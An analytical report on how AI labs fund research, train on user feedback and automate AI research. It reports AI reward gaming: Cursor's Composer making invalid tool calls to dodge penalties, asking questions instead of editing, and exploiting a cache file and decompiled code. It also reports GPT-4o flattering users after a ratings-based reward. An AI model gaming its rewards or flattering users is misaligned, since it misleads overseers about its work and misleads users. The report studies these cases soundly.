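The share sale also shows how weaker expectations can lower a company's valuation. In late October, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to sell about $100 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. Revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Wilkins (2026), in *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data*, described previously loyal investors who doubted that the company could reach $2 trillion. Anthropic eventually sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.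 The slowdown may explain part of the difference, but shares in several companies that rent out AI computing had also fallen more than 30% in October.

Some of this investment comes from the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Anthropic can spend this money on the investors' own data centres. Amazon gains a large customer as well as a share of the company, so it may invest on terms that an ordinary investor would refuse. Amazon still needs Anthropic to find customers of its own, because otherwise Amazon is paying for Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips.

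Laboratories can raise money without sales. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, raised about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025. That would have paid for less than a month of Anthropic's computing at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. Investors will fund research because of the founders' reputations, but they have invested far more in companies with successful products.

### Contracts for future computing power

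Press reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing range from about $441 billion to almost $900 billion. The figures cover different things and different dates.

Tully's $441 billion is the narrowest count. It starts with seven contracts in the October prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, with suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Tully counts only the part that Anthropic cannot cancel, which is about 70% of that total.

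Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion from the same prospectus. This is more than the full value of the seven contracts, so it must include other agreements, and it probably includes spending that Anthropic could still cancel. The amendment replaced both estimates with an official total of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. This total covers purchase agreements and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after September and some that have not begun. It grew partly because Anthropic kept signing agreements. The company's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

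EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the official total of $895.4 billion includes about $213.8 billion for agreements that Anthropic has the right to end or that will begin only if certain conditions are met. Without them, $681.6 billion remains. The total also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for computing arrangements with no fixed price.

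A contract with SpaceX shows how much the method of counting can matter. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Payments from October 2026 to the end of the term would total about $40 billion, but Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion of that if it gave notice at the start of the period.

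The payments extend over nearly two decades, with about $447.5 billion due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year. That would not quite cover those payments, even before salaries, and Anthropic would have to draw on investors' cash.

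Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments to Anthropic, which had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. About 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can use less next month or switch to a competitor. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's commitments to buy computing power could put great pressure on its profits if demand slows.

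This mismatch influences how quickly a fall in sales would affect research. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity whether it uses it or not. If customers left, the company could give the unused capacity to its researchers for as long as it could keep paying. The commitments also put pressure on Anthropic to release better models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so a laboratory that stopped improving could struggle to win the sales it was relying on to meet its commitments.

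### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Sales help research only if they pay for more chips than customers use.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion. After paying for inference, it had at most $1.7 billion left for research compute, about a third of what that compute cost, and investors paid for the rest.

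That estimate dates from when OpenAI's business was much smaller. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT every week, so inference probably takes a larger share. Anthropic's filing doesn't give a newer split between research and inference, but we can use the company's total spending to test how much serving customers could have reduced research.

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent an average of $1.46 billion a quarter on compute for all purposes. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion. If customers used 80% of that, research would still have received about $2 billion, more than the whole company spent in an average quarter a year earlier. Research would have received less than $1.46 billion only if customers used more than 85%. Sales almost certainly increased Anthropic's research compute, even after subtracting the chips used to serve customers.

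Higher prices weaken this argument a little, because some of the extra dollars bought expensive short-term capacity rather than more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same problem across the industry. Revenue buys compute, which keeps what Todd calls a "flywheel" turning. But the price of renting chips, which had usually fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. When all laboratories have more money and chipmakers cannot quickly increase production, part of the money only raises prices. A laboratory with fast-growing sales can outbid its rivals, but this leaves fewer chips for other companies.

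Over several years, the same demand pays for new factories and data centres, which increase the total supply of computing power. In the short term, sales therefore do more to expand a single laboratory's computing power than the whole industry's, and the difference shrinks as supply catches up with demand.

Price cuts also leave less money for research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The same chips therefore earned less. If competition keeps forcing prices down, each dollar of sales will leave less for research unless the cost of serving customers falls at the same rate.

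A limit on internal use would probably free few chips. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the company's median researcher spent roughly $600 a day on coding agents in late August 2026. At that rate, a hypothetical thousand researchers working 250 days a year would spend $150 million, less than half a percent of the $34 billion of total costs in the OpenAI accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined. This estimate leaves out the experiments that agents start, which may use far more computing power than the agents themselves. Those experiments could continue under a limit if people designed them.

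### Compute multipliers and "closing the loop"

Anthropic told investors it was buying more than chips. In a video for the share sale, which Willison transcribed, the cofounder Tom Brown said the company aims to increase its "total effective compute". This is its physical computing capacity multiplied by the "compute multipliers", or gains in algorithmic efficiency, that its researchers discover.

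Brown gave the example of a model that takes 100 units of compute to train. With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic could train the same model with 25 units. It could also use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have taken 400.

If one method doubles efficiency and another triples it, the two together could let each chip do the work of six. The gain would be smaller if both methods removed the same waste. Brown also wanted his audience to buy shares, and the video contains no measurements of how well the gains combine.

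The formula separates the effect of sales from the effect of internal use. Suppose that in one year, extra revenue lets Anthropic double its chips while its researchers, with help from Claude, find a fourfold multiplier. Effective compute grows eightfold. If a limit on internal use meant that they found only a twofold multiplier, effective compute would grow fourfold, with the new chips and the multiplier each contributing a doubling. If they found no new multipliers, it would still double because of the new chips.

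Internal use can also help Anthropic get more computing power for its money. Claude runs on four families of chips, so Anthropic can buy from whichever supplier has capacity, but each family needs its own software. Adding a family used to take dozens of engineers several months. When Anthropic began using chips from AMD in 2026, Brown said, Mythos got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help. Under a strict limit on internal use, Anthropic would need people to do this work, and new capacity could sit idle for longer.

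Brown expects Claude to eventually find multipliers entirely by itself. Anthropic calls the stage at which Claude builds its own successors "closing the loop." In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to reach that stage.

The amendment was more cautious. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had failed to notice in time that its research had sped up greatly, and that this could happen again. Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models fully autonomously without meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible, and that it was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge.

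These passages suggest that a limit on internal use could also affect the revenue channel. If investors are paying partly for the prospect of Claude improving itself, a lasting limit would lower what they expect Anthropic to earn, and they might invest less. The effect would be strongest for a company that limited itself while its competitors did not, because a rule for every laboratory would leave their relative positions much the same. Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short to make much difference to investors.

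### Research without product sales

Sales have helped pay for the growth in Anthropic's training compute, although METR found that this growth did not explain the company's recent acceleration. Without sales, the growth would eventually stop, and the effect on research would depend on how much other money Anthropic could spend.

If Anthropic had ended all sales on 1 October 2026, its research might have gone faster for some months, because the chips that served customers would have been free for experiments. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for the $69.8 billion of contracts due in the following year and a good part of its other costs. But it could not have paid $447.5 billion before 2031. Without sales, it would have had little chance of raising the difference, so it would have had to cancel the contracts it could and renegotiate the rest.

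Tadepalli's formula, which has an exponent of 0.45 on computing power for experiments, gives a rough idea of the eventual slowdown. If losing its sales left Anthropic with a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have had, algorithms would improve about 54% as fast with the same staff. Smaller training runs would slow its models' progress further. The figure of a quarter is only an illustration, but the company's research compute could easily fall that far once its savings ran out.

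OpenAI has relied more on outside capital than Anthropic has. Close to half of the $34 billion of costs in its accounts went to Microsoft, which is both its largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference. That could cover costs of $34 billion a year for about three and a half years without any revenue, although a growing laboratory's costs are unlikely to stay at that level. In the short term, OpenAI's research therefore depends less on current sales than it would without these reserves. But investors supplied the money because they expected ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products to earn it back. If those products disappeared, research might continue at roughly its current pace for a year or two, then slow as sharply as Anthropic's would.

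Google could continue for much longer. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Google also designs its own AI chips. If it stopped selling access to its Gemini models, it would lose some income and some of its reasons to invest, but it could still use AI to improve its search engine and advertising. Its research might slow by only a few percent at first, because in the same formula a 10% cut in compute for experiments reduces progress in algorithms by less than 5%.

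Some of what customers pay for Claude also reaches Google, which owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Google can spend its profit on training Gemini.

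## Cursor and ChatGPT: training models on what users do

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models complete a programmer's lines or carry out whole tasks. It has described in unusual detail how it trains models on its customers' reactions. The gains it has reported from this training are modest. Training on synthetic tasks, which Cursor increasingly builds with its own models, produced larger gains. A limit on internal use would therefore restrict the synthetic tasks more than the customer data.

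### From a keypress to a model update

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an independent open-source imitation that records a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

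To train on these records with reinforcement learning, the developer first gives each outcome a number, called a reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, Cursor used the example of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

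0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this reward therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that, so Cursor's engineers don't have to write a separate rule about when to interrupt.

The training program then works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would have affected the probability of the suggestion. It moves the weights according to the formula

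change in weights ∝ reward × gradient of log(probability of the suggestion)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the suggestion more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. A single keypress is poor evidence of whether a suggestion was good, because programmers sometimes accept bad code by mistake or reject good code in a hurry, so the program averages over a very large number of suggestions before each update.

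In its basic form, the calculation works only for suggestions that the current model made. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, so the old records become less useful. Cursor therefore has to release each new version before it can collect the next batch of data. In 2025, this took one and a half to two hours for Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. A laboratory that kept a model secret could try the same method on its own staff, but would have far fewer responses to learn from.

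Cursor reported that the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones. That makes the editor more pleasant to use, but it is little evidence that the model could write code its predecessor couldn't.

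### Composer's gains from live use and from simulation

Composer is Cursor's family of coding agents, which can read files, run commands and make changes across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company extended the Tab method to Composer. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and checks the new version on its own tests. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

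In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many update cycles produced these gains. A 2% improvement would be much more valuable if it recurred every week than if it took several months.

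Composer's scores on CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, rose much more between versions. These scores come from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Developer | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 36.0 |
| Composer 1 | Cursor | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | Anthropic | 58.2 |
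| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 63.9 |

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Together these steps raised the model's CursorBench score by 25 points. That gain isn't directly comparable to the live comparison's results, because CursorBench measures how well a model completes difficult tasks, while the live comparison measured how users reacted to ordinary ones. Still, Cursor's published evidence for training in simulation is much stronger than its evidence for training on live use.

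Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program but leaves the tests that check for it. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature and earns a reward when the tests pass, so nobody has to use the product or rate the answer.

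However, Jackson and colleagues write that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Real users give vague instructions, change their minds and know things about a project that they never wrote down. Federico Cassano of Cursor also said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks there to earn a better reward.

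### How Composer gamed its rewards

During live training, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other trick, which was harder to spot, was to ask a question instead of making a risky change. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by not editing. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

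Synthetic tasks had similar problems. In one exercise where a feature had been deleted, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the missing code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a programming interface.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and will object when it isn't. They conclude that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward accurately captures what users want. But users can only object to faults they notice, and they may like some faults.

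### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the update came about. OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether people like the answer. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault, but users' ratings as a whole can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update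 had together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

The weight given to user ratings can change which answers training encourages. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 3 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.5 to 7.2. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.5. Training then makes flattery more common, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main reward.

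The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

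The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just used for training. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Real-world use helped reveal the problem within days of the model's public release.

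Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Cursor has a partial safeguard that a chat company lacks, because users usually get annoyed within the hour when a program doesn't run, but may stay pleased with bad relationship advice for months.

### Experiments on user feedback

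Meta tested the effect of giving user approval more influence on training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained a small model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward to train a 70-billion-parameter chat model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

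Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a separate automated evaluation, not from the users in the trial. The model said "bye" more because people often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which taught it to end conversations. In extreme cases, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues also found that their heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

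The 28% gain is well beyond chance, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its margin of error ran from less than 1% to almost 19%, and it would be wider if the calculation had allowed for one person sending many prompts instead of treating every prompt as independent. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, so a laboratory could collect millions of these reactions without making its model better at designing experiments.

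Users' corrections contain more information than their ratings, because a correction shows what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that programmers finally kept, whether they had accepted, changed or ignored the model's suggestion. Another AI model trimmed each piece of code to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters removed faulty or sensitive examples.

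Tencent's tool had more than 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The training set contained 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months of training and adjustment, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

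Dong and colleagues did not report a randomised trial, and other changes during the five months may have contributed to these results. The AI-written share of all code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, much less than the acceptance rate. As with Cursor's Tab model, part of the improvement may have come from making fewer unwanted suggestions, since the researchers included examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing.

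The model was also small (about 7 billion parameters), so it probably had more to learn from its users than a frontier model would. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a quick compromise rather than the best solution. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a model that writes better code than most of its users could get worse by imitating them.

Researchers disagree about how useful feedback from ordinary conversations is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on it improved results on MTBench, a set of conversational questions, but not on a harder benchmark. When a strong model used a user's complaint to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the new answer was not necessarily better than one the strong model wrote from scratch.

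In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the way researchers measure the benefit. They created problems with known solutions and compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the ones that hadn't fixed it. Earlier studies that relied on AI judges may therefore have underestimated the value of feedback. However, the model in this experiment could read the feedback while revising an answer. Training is harder because it has to improve the model's answers to other people's questions.

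Companies with large chat products have not settled how to use such signals either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, describes how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

### Which sessions developers may train on

Whether a developer can train on a session depends largely on whether the user has a personal or business account. The table gives the main rules from the terms that four developers published in 2025.

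| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed unless the user opts out | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Allowed if the user's privacy setting permits it | Only if the customer opts in |
| Google | Allowed unless the user turns off the activity setting | Not for paid services without permission |
| Cursor | Allowed unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | Not by default, because team accounts start in Privacy Mode |

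Until 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train on consumers' conversations, except those that users submitted as feedback or that its safety systems flagged. On 28 August 2025, it announced that people with free, Pro and Max accounts would have to choose whether to allow training, and it later set 8 October as the deadline. In the notice to existing users, the switch allowing training was already on. If people left it on, Anthropic could keep their new and resumed conversations for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days.

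The change also covered sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through those accounts. Anthropic told users that their data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The company did not change the rules for business products or for developers who paid for direct access to the models.

These exceptions matter for AI research because a company that trains large models probably has a business account, while a student who trains a small model at home may well have a personal one. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, probably mainly businesses, so the company earns a lot from sessions that it cannot train on unless the customer agrees.

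Grok 4.5 shows how much data can remain after such exclusions. Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed the model together and released it on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of programmers working with agents. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company five weeks after the model's release.

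Grok 4.5 would be the best test of whether usage data can improve a frontier model, but Cursor has not published a comparison with a version trained without that data. The companies had also planned to use ten times as much total computing power for their joint model as for Composer 2.5, so any improvement over Composer 2.5 could come from the extra computing power. The model's CursorBench score isn't conclusive either, because Cursor accidentally included an earlier copy of its own code in the training data, and the benchmark draws on that code.

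### What could replace usage data

A laboratory can pay experts to write problems, solve them and grade a model's attempts. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts for AI developers, reported in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That would buy about 17,600 hours of work a day. Anthropic spent an average of about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so paying all of Mercor's experts at the October 2025 rate would have added only about 1.4% to that.

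Experts are probably better than customers at teaching models specific, difficult skills. A laboratory could hire a hundred machine-learning researchers to diagnose failed training runs and explain their reasoning, which few customers would do for free. But the tasks experts write are less varied than real work, because somebody has to think of each one. Customers bring unfamiliar software, incomplete instructions and problems that nobody anticipated.

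Synthetic tasks cost less per example and are easier to produce in large numbers. For Grok 4.5, engineers described a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the training environment. Cursor estimated that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It presented this as one way its previous model had sped up work on the next.

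Later models relied heavily on other models' output too. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run that included selected model-generated data on reasoning and technical concepts. Cursor also had Grok 4.5 produce new worked examples for Grok 4.6. *Introducing Grok 4.7* emphasises a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours.

Lee Robinson of Cursor described these methods as two loops in a talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). In the outer loop, Cursor learns what to improve from users' ratings, comments and live trials. In the inner loop, it turns those weaknesses into difficult tasks and trains the model on them. Robinson saw more opportunity to speed up the inner loop, where Cursor can run many experiments at once and use its best model to produce smaller ones that grade answers.

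A limit on internal use would mainly restrict the inner loop. Cursor's agents could no longer build training environments or run experiments for its researchers. Under a strict rule, the company might also have to stop using its own models to grade answers or sort users' complaints. It could still collect the complaints, but people or simpler software would have to turn them into training tasks. Usage data would become more valuable to Cursor because its cheapest substitute would be harder to make, but each piece would also take more work to use.

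Outside suppliers could restore part of the inner loop. A firm could use a model bought from the laboratory to build training environments, then sell them to the laboratory. The laboratory's own staff would not have used the model for AI research, so whether this broke the rule would depend on how the rule treated contractors.

### Learning from outside engineers

A laboratory that obeyed a limit on internal use could still learn from its customers how people do AI research. Suppose a graduate student asks the laboratory's coding agent why a small model has stopped improving during training. The agent suggests lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. That doesn't help, but the student then finds thousands of duplicates in the data, and removing them fixes the problem. If the student's account allows training on its data, the laboratory has a record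 of a wrong diagnosis and the right one, which it can use to train the next model.

The laboratory would lose similar records from its own researchers. Cursor's engineers use its models throughout the day and report their faults, and the company builds CursorBench from their coding sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten for two widely used public benchmarks, and comes with a much shorter description. Under a limit, engineers could still use the models for work unrelated to AI research, such as improving the editor's menus, but the company would lose the sessions in which they trained models, which are the most relevant to AI research.

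Outside sessions would only partly replace internal ones. Few people outside the frontier laboratories manage training runs on thousands of chips, and those who do tend to work for companies that keep their data out of training. Outsiders run many small experiments, which teach some of the same skills in writing code, debugging and interpreting results. Sessions with university groups and hobbyists could therefore improve a model's help with routine research more than its judgement about very large training runs.

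Feedback also arrives more slowly as tasks get longer. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to their users every few hours or less often, which will provide fewer but clearer judgements because the user will assess finished work. An AI experiment may take days, and its result may not show whether the agent chose the experiment badly or the idea was wrong. Rewards from live use are therefore likely to improve coding sooner than the choice of experiments.

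Some people support a limit on internal use only because they want to remove the extra speed that AI gives to research. They would not object to most of this learning, since laboratories learned from their customers before they had capable research agents. They would object if a laboratory learned from customers to make up for work that the limit stops its staff and agents from doing, for example by offering free coding tools to university researchers in exchange for permission to train on their sessions.

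## Autoresearch: AI research done outside the laboratories with released models

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, left an AI coding agent running for two days to find faster ways of training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it took 11% less time to train.

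A limit on internal use would not have restricted this work, because Karpathy did not work for a model developer. Other outsiders have since run longer and more expensive searches with newer models. They have found real improvements, but mostly small ones to small models, and they can seldom afford to test whether these also help in a commercial model. A laboratory can afford that test, so a published result may be more useful to the laboratory than to the people who found it.

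### How autoresearch works

Karpathy released a simplified version of the system, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training code. The agent may change anything in this file, including the network's structure, the number of examples in each batch and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights). A person writes the third file, which contains instructions in plain English.

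The agent edits the second file, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one chip and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and discards it otherwise, then tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. A larger network processes fewer examples in five minutes, so it improves the score only if the benefit of its size outweighs the loss of training examples.

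The score is the number of bits per byte on validation text, which the model has not trained on:

bits per byte = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and N is the length of the text in bytes. Better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable when the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

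A change can also improve the score by luck, because two runs of the same code rarely score the same. If an agent tried 100 useless changes, the best of them would typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Karpathy found that two changes from one session gave no benefit in the next. One of them was a new random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights, which could hardly have helped except by chance.

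Users can choose the model that drives the search. Karpathy suggested Claude or OpenAI's Codex, but the record of the two-day run includes only the phrase "a private version of autoresearch", not the model's name. Claude is more likely. According to the newsletter Latent Space, another user's Claude Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments, while Karpathy complained that Codex could not run the loop properly. The private version must also have differed a little from the public one, because 700 experiments in two days is more than 12 an hour.

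### Which changes survived

Karpathy had spent two decades training neural networks and thought the code was already well tuned. On the podcast No Priors, he described two oversights that the agent corrected overnight. One group of the model's parameters lacked weight decay, a small pull toward zero that keeps weights from growing too large. The code also used poor values for the settings that determine how strongly past updates influence the next one. Such settings interact, so correcting one can change the best value of another, which makes tuning them by hand tedious.

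In a separate session of ten and a half hours, the agent improved the score by 2.8%, from 0.998 to 0.970. According to adlrocha in *Auto-research*, the largest gain came from halving the batch size. The other main gains came from changing the network's depth and how it encodes word positions, and from adding weight decay to parameters that had lacked it.

Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Those methods mostly try random or evolutionary variations within limits that a person sets. Karpathy replied that a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. The agent did have much more freedom than AutoML, but in the first rounds it mostly adjusted settings, as AutoML does.

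Karpathy used nanochat, an open-source project for training small chat models, to check whether the gains carried over. Its contributors compete to train a model on a machine with eight chips in as little time as possible, while matching GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Karpathy applied the changes the agent had found on a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records a fall in training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Over five runs, the model averaged 0.269 on a set of 22 tests, above GPT-2's 0.257. The public version of autoresearch doesn't use those tests, so the agent had probably found better training methods and not just ways to fit its validation text.

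The other records show how this compares with what people found.

| Change | Found by | Hours to match GPT-2 | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, January 2026 | – | 3.04 | – |
| Less precise, faster arithmetic | People | 2.91 | 4% |
| Larger batches | People | 2.76 | 5% |
| A different training dataset | People | 2.02 | 27% |
| First round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |
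| Second round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.65 | 8% |

For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project. The agent produced more tuning and new pieces of network structure, some of which helped. The two rounds together saved less time than switching to a dataset published by the chipmaker Nvidia, which a user had noticed after Karpathy had tried several others without success. At the $24 an hour given in the documentation for the project, *nanochat*, the first round of autoresearch made each training run about $5 cheaper.

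People quickly began using the method to improve other models. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, ran it overnight on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

### Agents that rewrite agents, and an open AlphaEvolve

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. Unlike Autoresearch, which changes how a model learns, it changes the software around a finished model. A coding agent is a model plus a program that gives it tools, instructions and a way to check its work. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own program, and tests the new version on programming problems. It adds working versions to the archive, including some that score below the current best, because a weak version may lead to a strong one several rewrites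 later.

The researchers ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet over about two weeks, at a cost of roughly $22,000. The share of problems solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Claude's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and procedures, such as trying several solutions and choosing among them. A laboratory can copy improvements like these without a training run, but a stronger model may benefit less from them.

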